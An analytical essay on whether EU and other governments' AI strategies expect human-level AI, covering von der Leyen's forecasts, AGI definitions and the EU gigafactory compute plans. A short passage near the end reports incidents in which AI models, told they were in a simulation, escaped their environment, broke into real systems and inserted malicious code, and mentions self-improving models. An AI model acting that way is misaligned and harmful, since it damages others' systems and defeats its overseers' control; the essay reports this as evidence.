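# Expectations of human-level AI in the strategies of Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the European Union

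## What would count as a government expecting human-level AI?

Between 2023 and 2026, Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the European Union published strategies, laws, defence papers, computing plans and foresight studies on artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same years, the heads of leading AI companies predicted that machines would soon match or surpass people at most kinds of thinking. A government that believed them would have reason to rethink most of its AI policy, from how it retrains workers to how much computing capacity it buys. It is hard to tell from the documents whether any of these governments did, because the terms for such AI have no settled meaning and official texts differ a good deal in how binding they are.

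### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. "Human-level AI" is a plainer term, and it also covers official wording that avoids the acronym, such as "human reasoning". Superintelligence is more advanced. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used the word more loosely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, quotes him as willing to use it for AI that makes scientific discoveries people could not make on their own.

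The terms "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI" sound similar to AGI but do not imply human-level ability. A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many different tasks, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. In the EU this is a legal category, and the makers of such models have duties whether or not anyone thinks the models are close to AGI. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a law about it need not reflect any view of how capable AI will become.

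AGI has several published definitions, which measure different things. Futurism quotes OpenAI describing it as a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The AI takes the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people, and only a combined score of 100% counts as AGI. The researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, using a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI.

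Suppose a system writes, programs and analyses documents better than most adults, but cannot retain what it learned last month. It counts as AGI if the term means beating the average person at many mental tasks. It does not qualify under *A Definition of AGI*, because long-term memory is one of the listed abilities and strength in the others does not make up for lacking it. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much paid work it can do, which would first have to be worked out.

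Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a more formal version of this exercise, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. The test-battery and puzzle definitions did not, and neither did Google DeepMind's scale, which put the leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". OpenAI's economic definition was inconclusive without data on how far AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and some of the evidence is now out of date. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test. By mid to late 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected the top score to reach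 96.5% before 2027, though perhaps under easier conditions than the competition's.

Better systems will pass more of these tests, but the results help little with an official text that leaves "AGI" undefined, because it contains no commitment that a reader could check. Aguilera Briones adds that a state can build its own computing centres and still judge progress by a threshold that a foreign company defined, which matters for governments keen on technological sovereignty.

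### The documents

A sentence about AGI carries more weight in a statute than in a conference speech. Practice varies between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

| Document | Who approves it | How far it commits a government |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature; in the EU, normally the Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Binding until the legislature changes it, though spending usually needs a separate budget vote |
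| Strategy or plan | A minister or the cabinet; in the EU, the Commission | A statement of intent, which a later government can drop |
| Defence paper | The defence minister, often with the cabinet or head of government | A guide to forces and purchases; the public version may omit secret assessments |
| Speech | The speaker and the speaker's office | A political commitment at most, with no money or legal force of its own |
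| Foresight study | The unit that wrote it, or its parent department | None; it describes possible futures and often carries a disclaimer |
| Parliamentary report | The members of the committee | None; it makes recommendations that ministers may reject |

Even a strategy can commit a government to less than its tone suggests. The *National AI Plan* (2025), from the Australian Government Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that it "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action". Discussing AGI carries little risk in a foresight study or speech, so these may treat it more frankly than a ministry would. For the same reason, a frank passage in one of them is poor evidence of what the cabinet believes.

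### Mention, dated expectation and matching measure

Official passages about human-level AI fall into three grades. A *mention* only names human-level AI or superintelligence. A *dated expectation* indicates when such AI may arrive. For example, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. A *matching measure* is funding, a law or an institution whose stated reason is the arrival of much more capable AI.

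The stated reason matters because almost any spending on AI would be of some use if human-level AI came, so spending alone does not show that a government expects it. A country that builds a large computing centre to keep its start-ups at home ends up with the same chips as one that builds it because it expects AGI in 2028. This test is strict and will miss some cases. A ministry may buy chips with AGI in mind but write "productivity" in the budget request because that is easier to defend.

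A government can also reach one grade without the others. It could fund research on controlling superintelligence without saying when it expects human-level AI, or its leader could give a year in a speech without the government funding any related research.

In a passage on international cooperation in Australia's plan, published in December 2025, the department wrote that national security agencies work with partners on emerging threats, "such as the future prospect of AI systems achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". This counts as a mention because it names AGI, but not as a dated expectation, because "future prospect" could mean 2027 or 2060.

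It is harder to judge whether the plan's mention of AGI comes with a measure, because the plan also announces an AI safety institute, a government body that will test advanced models and study their risks. The department says the institute is needed to monitor and test "emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms", which could include AGI. But under the sentence that names AGI, the security agencies are responsible for that subject, and the institute has the broader job of advancing international understanding of AI risks. Based on the stated reasons, the passage therefore counts as a mention with neither a date nor a measure.

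### AI as part of the digital economy

The rest of the Australian plan mostly treats AI as a technology for people and firms to adopt, as they adopted computers and the internet, for the sake of productivity, jobs and better services. This digital-economy framing is common in official writing on AI. In their foreword, the ministers say they hope workers and businesses will "lead in the global digital economy", and that AI should enable workers' talents and "not replace them". The department plans to track progress through data on adoption, skills and responsible practice.

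None of this denies that human-level AI is possible, but it does seem to assume that AI will remain a tool that makes workers more productive. That is a large assumption compared with OpenAI's definition. If a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, an adoption survey would show that firms were using it but might not show that they no longer needed the staff.

A government could also use the framing while expecting a great deal of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median panellist expected AI to be comparable, by 2040, to a "technology of the century". A government could share that view and plan for a very large economic change without having any reason to write about AGI.

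### What silence can show

A government may leave human-level AI out of a document because it thinks the idea is fantasy, because it is unsure and prefers not to guess, because it expects AGI but worries about alarming voters and investors, or because the subject belongs to another department. Australia's plan shows why the last possibility matters. The department states that the plan is distinct from the work of the defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the plan's passage on AGI points to security agencies. If the sentence on AGI had been cut, the passage would not have mentioned the subject, but the agencies' work would have continued unchanged.

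A strategy's silence on AGI is evidence that the government doesn't expect it only to the extent that a government expecting AGI would have been less likely to stay silent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts at 50% on whether a government expects AGI soon. An industry ministry's strategy might leave out AGI 80% of the time if the government expected it and 95% of the time if it did not. If the strategy doesn't mention AGI, the observer should lower that estimate only to about 46%. A study written solely to list long-term risks might omit AGI only 20% of the time if the government expected it and 80% of the time otherwise. If that study omits AGI, the observer should go from 50% to 20%.

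If a foresight study or long-range risk assessment doesn't mention human-level AI, that is stronger evidence that the government doesn't expect it than the same omission in a plan for small-business adoption. The evidence is also stronger when several departments with different responsibilities all omit it, and when the document is recent, because the forecasts available to officials changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026.

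### The forecasts in 2023 and in late 2026

In 2023, an official who wanted a credible date for human-level AI would probably have turned to surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median answer in that year's survey was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. Aguilera Briones gives the definition of this term as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching this by 2027, and a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116.

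The 69-year gap between those answers is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every job. The review describes such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about AI are more likely to take part. The 2047 figure is therefore uncertain, though both 2026 works still cite it.

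Company leaders were already giving earlier dates in 2023. In May of that year, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In late 2025, Altman told the newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027.

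Altman then moved his dates even closer. In July 2026 he said that the "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). In an August interview with TIME for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). The estimate could still be right, but a ministry would want another source, because OpenAI would be judging its own product against its own definition while raising money on the promise of AGI.

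Metaculus users forecast two versions of AGI, which The Decoder broadly describes as human-like AI that can flexibly solve challenging tasks. In mid to late 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and November 2030 for the first "general" system, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the latter. A smaller group of users expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that would be early 2030, some months before the larger group's date for general AI. Medians from different groups are not always consistent with each other, and the mismatch is a reason not to rely on any single month.

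Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the earliest dates from outside the companies in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

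An estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. The project's forecasts have changed a good deal. In December 2025 it pushed back its date for the full automation of coding by three to five years. In August 2026 its most bullish forecaster still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

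None of the 2026 figures comes from a repeat of the 2023 researcher survey, so part of the apparent shift from the 2040s to around 2030 comes from comparing different groups and definitions. The shift still matters to officials drafting strategies. In 2023, they could cite the researchers' median and leave human-level AI to later ministers. A strategy written in late 2026 to run until 2030, however, covers the whole period in which Metaculus users expect weakly general AI to arrive, and ends within a year of their central date for the stronger kind.

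## Did AI approach human reasoning in 2026, as the Commission president expected?

In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), given on 20 May, Ursula von der Leyen said that when negotiators drew up the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She did not explain what she meant by "approach" or "human reasoning", or name a source for either date.

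Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. The EU plans its budget seven years at a time, and officials designed the current one, for 2021 to 2027, in 2019 and 2020. She told the conference that this budget commits 90% of its money from the start, and that its flexible instruments are worth less than 4% of the total. She thought this far too little, because nobody knows what the EU will face next. Her first example was AI, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves.

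The exact date hardly matters for budget planning. Planners should not rely on a forecast that can move by 24 years between one budget and the next, whether or not the new date is better than the old one. Von der Leyen drew much the same conclusion in the sentence after her forecast, calling it "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

Von der Leyen did not discuss how AI close to human reasoning could affect wages, employment and the national incomes on which member states' contributions largely depend. If her 2026 forecast is taken literally, such AI would exist before the EU spent any of its next budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. She mentioned AI only once more, in a list of sectors for a planned competitiveness fund. The Commission later proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028–2034, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in *Statement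 by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. But she had argued in May for flexibility to respond to emergencies of every kind, so the forecast counts as an expectation with a date but no matching measure.

### Where the two dates came from

Von der Leyen had been more cautious three months before the budget speech. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris on 11 February, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In the budget speech in May, she changed "some" to "we", which made the prediction the Commission's own.

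The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request about the May sentence. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied the sources and quotations behind the sentence. The ICCL identified them as statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three had a commercial interest in high expectations, but Amodei and Altman also see their companies' models before outsiders do, so their opinions have some value.

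The 2050 date roughly fits one well-known forecast of the time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave a median of about 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, gave a later date, with a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker.

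Both works are about AI that reaches human level or has an enormous effect, but von der Leyen spoke of AI *approaching* human reasoning, which should happen sooner. The 2050 date was probably somewhat late for that even in 2020, and it made the change in expectations look larger than it was.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. Its 73 signatories were based in Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later more than 200 people had signed, including Shrishak and Birhane, according to their *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The signatories worked in cognitive science, psychology and sociology as well as computer science.

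Their main complaint was that repeating the executives' remarks, which they called "marketing statements", without independent checks undermined Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge, according to the opening paragraphs reproduced by the blogger peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. They also thought the forecast was wrong, arguing that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE Project's summary of the letter, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Besides a retraction, they wanted the Commission to evaluate such claims properly and seek impartial scientific advice.

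Kris Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, argued that hype could lead the Commission to waste public money. He and Abeba Birhane gave the example of GPT@EC, the Commission's generative AI project, estimated to cost about €7 million over three years. This is weak evidence, since officials can want a chatbot without having any view on whether AI will approach human reasoning. Their better example is the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan also covers gigafactories, the very large computing centres the EU wants for training such models.

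According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson responded that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Von der Leyen had said "approach", while MLex's summary of the letter had AI *reaching* human-level reasoning, and the spokesperson denied the stronger version. The reply was still a retreat, because "We expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, and the spokesperson replaced it with a remark about the general direction of progress. One commenter on *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also read the speech in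 this weaker way, as a move towards earlier dates in general.

### What von der Leyen said afterwards

The main passage on AI in von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2025 Address*, delivered two months before the letter, contains no forecast. She called a European AI "essential for our future independence" and spoke of massive investment in gigafactories. On 16 September 2025, she set Europe the task of becoming one of the leading continents for AI over ten years, according to MLex's *Making EU a leader in AI is mission of next decade* (2025). That is a long timetable given her expectation that AI would approach human reasoning by the end of 2026.

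By the summer of 2026, the Commission president was concerned about access to AI models. US authorities had forced Anthropic to block its latest models over national security concerns. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* quotes her telling G7 leaders on 17 June that it was in both sides' interest for citizens and companies to "safely use the best AI models".

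In her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen made much stronger claims about AI's capabilities. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, report that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of the growing dangers of self-improving models. She said company heads "tell us that it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning AI that helps to improve itself. She argued that if the developers were clear about this, Europe should be too.

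Von der Leyen was again relying on chief executives, including Amodei. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces her phrase "pace the frontier" to an essay Amodei published four days earlier, which urged rival laboratories to slow down and let in outside evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the opposite position the day before the address. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained of hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

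Von der Leyen's case was still better than the one from 2025. A call to slow down is less obviously a sales pitch than a promise of superhuman machines, and she also cited recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

Von der Leyen's proposals were modest compared with the warnings. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the address, lists a meeting with the main frontier laboratories and further work with partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the UK among the partners. Stanciuc notes that von der Leyen did not say when the meeting would take place or which companies she would invite. The meeting is close to a matching measure because the stated reason for it is more capable AI, but no money, law or institution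 accompanies it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who welcomed her directness, said Brussels still had no credible answer for how it would deal with a system that might not stay under human control. The Commission's other AI initiatives, due in November, were for industrial uses in fields such as health, transport and manufacturing.

Von der Leyen also told the Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself to draw the greatest value from it. This argument repeats the digital-economy framing, and it works if the best AI remains a product that Europeans can buy. But the episode with Anthropic in June had shown that a foreign government could interrupt the supply. Nicole Lemke of the research group interface gave Soares and Jahangir another reason for doubt. She said that expertise at the frontier compounds, so Europe needs enough technical depth of its own to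 keep any lead in applications.

### What AI could do by late 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that the 2025 forecast was right. By June 2026 a statement published by Universiteit Leiden (2026) counted the field among those AI had most fundamentally affected, because machines were generating proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

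The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Human mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so on this problem AI did more than approach human reasoning. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a system can use software to check whether each step is valid, and there is no such check for a minister's decision about whether to close a hospital.

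Humanity's Last Exam is a broader test, with hard questions from many disciplines. In early 2025, a few months before the budget speech, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model had tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable. However, the testing firm Artificial Analysis got a similar score, 68%, when it ran another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a refined 1,000-question version in October, according to its *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). Hardly anyone could match the 2026 scores unaided, since nobody is an expert in so many subjects.

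Some of the same models were poor at recognising what they did not know. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it does not get right. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At that rate, a model that got 60 questions out of 100 right would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline about 16.

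Rates of bad guessing varied widely between companies. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Bad guessing is therefore not inherent to the technology, though a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer more often.

The security incidents point to a different weakness. A system that excels at proofs can still reason badly about its own situation. Anthropic described four of the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. The false briefing partly explains this, but Anthropic concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were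 real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

### Which readings came true

Because von der Leyen never defined her terms, the verdict depends on what "approach human reasoning" means:

| Reading | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves problems that have defeated expert mathematicians | True |
| AI answers expert-level questions in many disciplines | True |
| AI recognises the limits of its knowledge and situation as a careful person would | Not reliably; results differ widely between models |
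| AI matches people at most intellectual tasks | Not established; on Metaculus the median date for "general" AI was still November 2030 |
| Progress was faster than older forecasts suggested, the Commission's later version | True |

"Approach" most naturally means coming close without necessarily arriving, and in that sense the forecast was right about difficult, well-defined problems. It was wrong if the Commission president meant dependable judgement on all kinds of problems. Results published that autumn do not support the earlier Paris version, which set a deadline of February 2026.

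The scientists were therefore too confident in calling the statement inaccurate. Their complaint about its sources is stronger, because the results of 2026 could not have informed a speech given in May 2025. The Commission had adopted three executives' expectations as its own, and when the ICCL asked for the basis, the Commission supplied those executives' statements.

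## What AI capability do the EU's gigafactories assume?

In her Paris speech of February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, an initiative to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. These are computing centres about four times as large as the EU's biggest public AI supercomputers. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published two months later, included AGI in its case for gigafactories.

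### AGI in the AI Continent plan

The plan mentions AGI twice, both times in the section on gigafactories. In the first passage, the Commission notes that models have moved within two years from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents. It expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI, which it describes as handling highly complex and diverse tasks and "matching human capabilities". In the second passage, on finance, the Commission says that advancing the frontier, "including towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", also requires help for growing companies, and suggests that investment funds could supply capital for new models.

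Neither passage includes a date. "Next generation" sounds like a year or two away, but a leap *towards* AGI could still fall well short of AGI. Officials could have given a year, as von der Leyen did in her budget speech six weeks later.

Soon after the first passage, the Commission argues that leading the next wave of models takes much more computing power, and announces that the EU will invest in gigafactories. More capable AI was therefore one of the stated reasons for the spending, so the gigafactories, as the plan presented them, are a matching measure. However, they were meant to help Europe build such AI, and nothing in the measure prepares for its effects.

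The plan does not mention AGI under its other aims, which are more data, wider adoption, better skills and simpler rules. The Commission wants to pool data from fields such as health and energy. It notes that only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI in 2024, and offers small firms advice through a network of innovation hubs. One of its success stories is a Spanish textile company that uses AI to spot faults in fabric. The Commission also cites a survey finding that 61% of adult workers will need new skills because of AI, and plans an AI Skills Academy with apprenticeships and fellowships. It promises a help desk for companies covered by the AI Act, and would rather gain experience with that law before considering another.

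This is the digital-economy framing again, and it fits badly with the pages on gigafactories. According to the plan, taken at face value, machines may soon come much closer to matching human capabilities, and workers mainly need to learn how to use them. The Commission does not discuss what would happen to wages if employers could buy such machines instead of hiring. It comes closest in a footnote on the creative industries, where it wants AI to reinforce human creativity "rather than replace humans".

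The European Commission published its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025. It had said beforehand that the strategy was meant to speed up the use of AI in public services and in industries such as car-making, farming and pharmaceuticals. The published strategy also included a frontier AI initiative to bring European developers and researchers together on advanced models, though "frontier" does not refer to a particular level of ability.

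By the time the gigafactories went to tender, AGI was also no longer part of the public case for them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives technological leadership, resilience and strategic autonomy as the reasons for building them. Based on that wording, the project would no longer count as a matching measure.

### From AI factories to gigafactories

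EuroHPC is the EU's supercomputing body, which the Commission runs jointly with participating states and private members. Before the gigafactories, it set up "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical support. In April 2025 the best-equipped AI factories had up to 25,000 advanced AI chips. The plan called for up to five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000.

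EuroHPC needed a wider legal mandate for the gigafactories, and the Council provided one in Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026. According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, the regulation offered two ways to spend public money. The EU and participating states could help pay for the computing equipment, or they could promise to buy time on it. The tender uses the second method. The EU will commit up to the equivalent of 17% of the equipment's cost, and the states must at least match that. Private consortia have to finance construction themselves, but public customers will provide part of their income.

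When the call opened on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to seven sites. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the budget as up to €10 billion of EU and national money, which the Commission hopes will attract another €20 billion from private investors. Together, these would come to a little over €4 billion a site.

The EU's half of the public money is €5 billion, but it has committed only €1 billion, from the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget. The slides for EuroHPC JU's June *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) show how officials expected to divide the money between medium and large sites. The slides give chip numbers in "H100 equivalents", named after an Nvidia processor released in 2022.

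| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, second phase (provisional) | €400 million | €800 million |

These figures were preliminary, but ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports the same sums for large sites in the final call. The call gives the number of chips as a multiple of the number in Europe's most powerful AI factory, and that multiple rises to at least four in the second phase. A medium site would open with about as many chips as the best AI factories had in 2025.

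The schedule has slipped repeatedly. Under the plan, the call for tenders was due by the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU later moved it to "February 2026 or later", and it opened in July with a deadline of 12 November. In October the Commission postponed the deadline to 3 December because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November the organisers extended the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The December deadline for large sites did not change.

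The lack of early bids contrasts with 2025, when the Commission counted 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states, a response von der Leyen called "overwhelming". But an expression of interest was not binding, while a bidder has to show how it would finance a centre costing billions. Bidders also tend to wait until shortly before a deadline. In mid-November Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

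At a meeting of EU leaders on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She put the wider need at €500 billion, for purposes including computing power and Europe's own top models, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). She expected the money to come from private investors and the next EU budget. Disagreement among member states over how much of that budget to spend on competitiveness was holding up the gigafactories, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*.

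### What one gigafactory could train

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose a large site is finished and has 100,000 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that the site achieves 40% of its maximum speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

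100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

On the same assumptions, a large site in its first phase could manage about 1.2 × 10²⁶, and a medium one about 0.8 × 10²⁶. Europe could therefore use any of these sites to train models well above 10²⁵, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The gigafactories are harder to compare with the largest training runs of 2026, because the leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A finished gigafactory would need about five months to match that. Epoch AI also found that the computation used in the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that rate continued, the largest run of late 2026 would take around 3 × 10²⁷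 operations or more, at least ten times what a gigafactory could do in 90 days. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

More generous assumptions do not close the gap. A 180-day run would double the total, and so would 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 handles about twice as fast. Together they give 1.2 × 10²⁷. If EuroHPC selects the large sites in early 2027 and they take the permitted 18 months to open and 12 more to expand, they are unlikely to reach full size before late 2029. Frontier AI will probably have advanced considerably by then.

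The calculation also assumes that one customer has the whole site for three months, which is not what the Commission intends. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*, the Commission president said she wanted researchers, start-ups and public bodies such as hospitals to have affordable access. If public customers received a third of the computing time, roughly matching their financial contribution, they would share about 10²⁶ operations every 90 days. That is far more than a hospital needs to adapt an existing model to read scans, but probably less than a laboratory trying to build AGI would want.

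The plan does seem enormously ambitious about model size. The Commission wrote that gigafactories would train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", the adjustable values that a model learns. A common rule of thumb, from work by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each token takes about six operations per parameter. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters would therefore take about 10³⁰ operations and occupy the finished site for nearly a thousand years. Training at this scale would be feasible only for a "sparse" model that uses about 1% of its parameters for each token. The Commission may have had such a design in mind, or nobody may have checked whether the planned chips could train a model this large.

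The tender requires three to four times as many chips as Europe's best AI factories have. That would give European users far more computing power than they have now, whatever the leading AI companies do. If planners had based the target on a forecast of AGI, they would have had to estimate how much computing power AGI required and revise that estimate as the leading companies' training runs grew.

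### Customers, chips and laboratories

Weak demand is the most serious commercial risk. Seven finished sites would together have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents, and private customers would have to pay for most of that capacity. The tender lets hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, be anchor customers from the start and serve their own users outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Open Future points out that the companies big enough to fill a gigafactory are likely to include the American ones that Europe wants to depend on less.

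The Commission answers that the guaranteed public purchases reduce the risk for investors, and that any bidder relying on a few big customers must present a timetable for attracting a broader range of European customers. This could work, but only if European demand grows quickly and requires very large centres. If small, efficient models prove good enough for most firms, a cheaper network of ordinary data centres would serve them just as well.

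Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the chips will be American. Europe also makes few of the other components, and its electricity can cost two or three times as much as in the US and China, according to a Commission report cited by McNeil (2026) in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. The European Commission hopes that gigafactories will encourage European chip design and, in time, manufacturing. EuroHPC has a €240 million programme for chip design. In its slides, the EuroHPC JU only encourages bidding consortia to consider European hardware, mainly in the second phase and where it is competitive.

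Gigafactories may serve their purpose even with imported chips. Cytera (2026), in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, argues that Europe should support computing for AI without building a "semiconductor fortress". Chips in Europe are also harder to take away than access to a model on an American server, which European users lost in the Anthropic episode of June 2026. The US government could still cut off replacements, so the protection would last a few years at most. Ownership also matters. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the project but calls for European sovereignty in choosing the winners. Under the June slides, an EU-controlled company must lead each consortium, though other members may come from partner countries.

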